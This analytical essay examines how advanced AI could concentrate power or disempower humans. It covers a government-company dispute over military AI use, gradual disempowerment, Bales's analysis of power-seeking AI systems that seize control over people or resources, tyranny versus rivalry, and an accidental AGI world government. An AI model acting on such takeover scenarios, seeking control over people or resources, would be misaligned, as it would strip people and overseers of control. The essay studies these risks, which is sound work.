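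Throughout, Anthropic controlled how Claude behaved, while the Pentagon controlled whether it ran on military systems. Neither got what it wanted, since the Pentagon sought an unrestricted Claude and Anthropic sought to keep its military business on its own terms. The American state was also divided. In October, with the Pentagon's ban still in force, Anthropic agreed a 40 percent discount for federal, state and local agencies. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, the company says about 500 government organisations use Claude.

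An analyst can therefore count Anthropic's models as part of American power for some purposes, such as tax revenue or the work of civilian agencies, but not for unrestricted military use. If one company had much better AI than all the others, the Pentagon could not easily replace it and would have more reason to take control of it. Hadshar points out that closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

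### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The Pentagon and Anthropic were both organisations run by people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans as a whole could lose control of their economies, cultures and states even if no person or AI system tries to seize power. Their argument has four main premises:

- These systems serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't work without human labour and thought.
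- AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role.
- Competition will force companies and governments to use it, since those that insist on human involvement will lose to those that don't.
- Losses of influence in one system will spread to others, as when companies use profits from automation to lobby against limits on automation.

Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If machines did the work, most people would lose the income that now gives them influence as consumers. A state that got its revenue from AI profits would also have less reason to care about its citizens' welfare.

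Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while labour's share falls from 60 to 6 percent. Workers still earn 60 units, but they are relatively disempowered because they direct a much smaller part of the economy. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems also bid up the price of land and energy until 60 units no longer buys what people need.

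Humans could lose most of their influence without any single actor becoming dominant. For example, a thousand companies could each hold 0.1 percent of the economy, giving a concentration index of only 0.001, while AI systems make nearly all the decisions in every company. These AI systems might pursue a thousand different aims, in which case they wouldn't count as one group when measuring shares of power.

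People might keep their influence by owning the companies that replace them, directly or through public funds, and by taxing the rest. Norway has remained democratic even though its government receives a large income from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil. AI could also strengthen human influence. Hadshar suggests that it might make direct democracy more practical by combining many people's preferences, and that capable AI advisers could narrow the gap between ordinary people and experts.

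Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and taxes could keep people comfortable, but expect AI-driven companies to use their wealth to weaken political support for redistribution. This is plausible, but it depends on how far their second and third premises hold in practice. Competition pushes companies to automate only where automation is profitable, and governments have often restricted profitable practices, such as child labour. The third premise is also weaker in a world with one dominant actor, because an actor with no serious rival could keep people involved without being overtaken.

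The paper reaches these conclusions by reasoning about incentives, not by measuring a loss of influence that has already happened. If labour's share of income fell as companies adopted AI, that would be some evidence for the argument, but a stable share would not refute it, because the argument concerns AI that can do nearly everything.

### Whether gains for AI are losses for people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks whether humans must lose power if AI systems deliberately seek and gain a lot of it, a question that discussions of AI takeover often skip. The answer depends on which kind of power the systems gain. AI systems and people can both gain power to produce results, but if AI systems gain illegitimate control over people, those people lose power by definition.

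The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal. Bales notes that this argument concerns power to produce results, so it doesn't directly imply human disempowerment. Reaching that conclusion requires a further step. AI systems might seek control over people, to use their labour or stop them from interfering, or they might take so many resources that people are left with too little.

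The first step requires AI of intermediate strength. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. The step also depends on force working better than trade. An AI system might do better by paying people than by attacking them, since an attack would risk retaliation, perhaps by people working with other AI systems.

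The second step requires AI systems to have vast, open-ended goals, for which more resources are always better, but it doesn't require them to need or fear people. A system trying to make as much money as possible, forever, might have a reason to take over the world's farmland, but one asked to advise on a single stock trade in the next minute has none.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. People could be dominated, lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, or lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. One loss can occur without the others. In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. People could live well in that scenario, with at least as much power to produce results as they have today, while their share of total power fell almost to nothing.

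The paper concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if all the strong assumptions about AI hold, but that existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. It concerns AI systems that actively seek power, so it doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires no such motive. Its distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment still applies to their case. Relative disempowerment is a loss of one's share of power, and a person could reasonably care much more about absolute disempowerment.

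### Tyranny or rivalry

Hadshar objects to concentrated power mainly because it could lead to tyranny. People willing to seize power are more likely than most to be cruel or selfish, and even well-meaning rulers have less reason to consider others once nobody can remove them. She cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979. Vietnam's army drove them from power, but a regime that dominated the whole world would have no neighbour to remove it. Hadshar also argues that even a kind ruler would impose a narrow set of values and might make one era's moral mistakes permanent.

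There are also serious arguments that concentrated power would be safer. When several countries or companies race to build advanced AI, each has a reason to take less care over safety, while a single developer could take its time. A single dominant power would also have no equal to fight, and if only one actor had AI that can help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. If each actor with such AI independently had a 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance that at least one did so would be 2 percent with one actor and about 18 percent with ten.

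That calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad and equally reversible. If one of ten actors turns to tyranny or starts an attack, the other nine can resist it. A world with only one actor has fewer chances for something to go wrong, but it may be unable to recover because nobody can resist that actor.

Hadshar replies that there are other ways to reduce the dangers of rivalry, such as regulation, international agreements and better methods for controlling AI. Her stronger point is that even if a monopoly would be safe once established, that isn't a reason to race towards one. Governments that believe the winner will rule the world have more reason to take risks, steal technology or attack first. She also considers the argument that a perfectly secure ruler would have no practical reason to repress anyone and might share enormous wealth, but she isn't persuaded, because rulers can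 also be cruel out of spite or ideology.

A society can limit who controls dangerous technology without putting one person in charge of everything else. For example, an agency could control the most dangerous AI and still answer to courts, voters and several governments. Concentrating a particular capability, concentrating power among states and concentrating power within a state are separate choices, and much of the disagreement about whether concentration is good comes from treating them as one.

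### A world government that nobody planned

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first organisation to build AGI might end up governing the world without having set out to. The organisation's board decides what values and instructions its AI follows. If the AI then improves itself very quickly, the organisation gains such a lead that it could disarm other countries, stop their AI programmes or claim resources in space. The board would decide whether to share this power.

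An AI project could become a world government only if the AI does what the project's board wants, the AI improves fast enough and for long enough to create an overwhelming lead, and other countries fail to stop the project in time. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state could see what was happening and take the company over. A group of allied governments would be the hardest for outsiders to stop.

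The note describes itself as a work in progress and its recommendations as weakly held. It recommends a project run by several democratic governments, under an agreement that expires after a set number of years. Votes would be weighted so that small countries didn't have far more power per person than large ones. The weights would be fixed so that a country couldn't gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital people.

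The note's case against including every country rests partly on numbers. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion is only about tenfold. But comparing multiples makes the exclusion of billions of people look minor, and those people might reasonably disagree. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was still 31 percent.

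The weakest part of the plan may be the expiry date. The note's model is Intelsat, a satellite organisation that member governments set up under a temporary agreement, which they later renegotiated. Those governments had armies and economies that Intelsat couldn't threaten. If an AI project were more powerful than all its members together, they could enforce the expiry date only through limits they had already built into the AI.

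### What middle powers could keep

Countries with large economies but no leading AI developer, often called middle powers, would need a source of influence other than their own frontier models. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has argued that these countries can't expect to match the leaders and should instead secure dependable access to the best models and build up things the leaders need in return.

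Some countries outside the leading AI project already have leverage over it. Forethought notes that they could threaten to withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain unless the project gave them access to its AI. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could make that threat most credibly. They would have to make it before the project had all the chips it needed. If they joined a multinational project, they would give up some of this leverage in return for votes, so the voting rules would matter a great deal to them.

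Hadshar suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more governments can run AI. Controlling the chips doesn't give a host government the weights of a foreign company's best model, but the government could run open-weight models, which are some months behind. Those would be enough to keep public services and many businesses running, though perhaps not to withstand a front-runner whose AI was improving very fast.

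Forethought also wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. This is partly in the project's own interest, since a country that expected to lose its independence might steal the model or attack the data centres. Such assurances are hard to make credible, because other countries have little reason to trust a promise from an overwhelmingly powerful actor unless something still constrains it.

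### Forecasts of shares and of domination

Some forecasts give future shares of computing power. In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, close to the roughly 10 percent that Epoch AI later estimated. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American government makes other companies sell most of their compute to the leading one, whose share rises from 20 to 50 percent. The American share doesn't change, so a forecast by country would not show this shift. AI 2027 bases its figures on projections of chip production and on tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies. The projections can be reasonably accurate a year or two ahead, but the exercises only show what a few players thought plausible.

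No comparable number exists in Hadshar's article or Forethought's note for the chance that one actor will dominate the world. Hadshar calls the probability of extreme concentration high enough to be very concerning but far from certain, and Forethought says only that an accidental world government is worth taking seriously. The forecasts that Hadshar cites cover events that might make domination easier:

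| Event | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | published AI researchers |
| All human occupations are fully automatable | 50% by 2116, about 20% by 2050 | the same researchers |
| Technological progress becomes explosive within two years of human-level AI | 20% | the median researcher in that survey |
| A G20 country fields a lethal weapon that needs no human decision | 30% by 2030 | users of the forecasting site Metaculus |

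The first two rows show how unreliable such answers are. An AI that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, but the researchers' dates for the two are 69 years apart. They also answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress. Multiplying the rows together wouldn't give the probability of domination, because the events aren't independent and each could happen while many countries and companies still share power.
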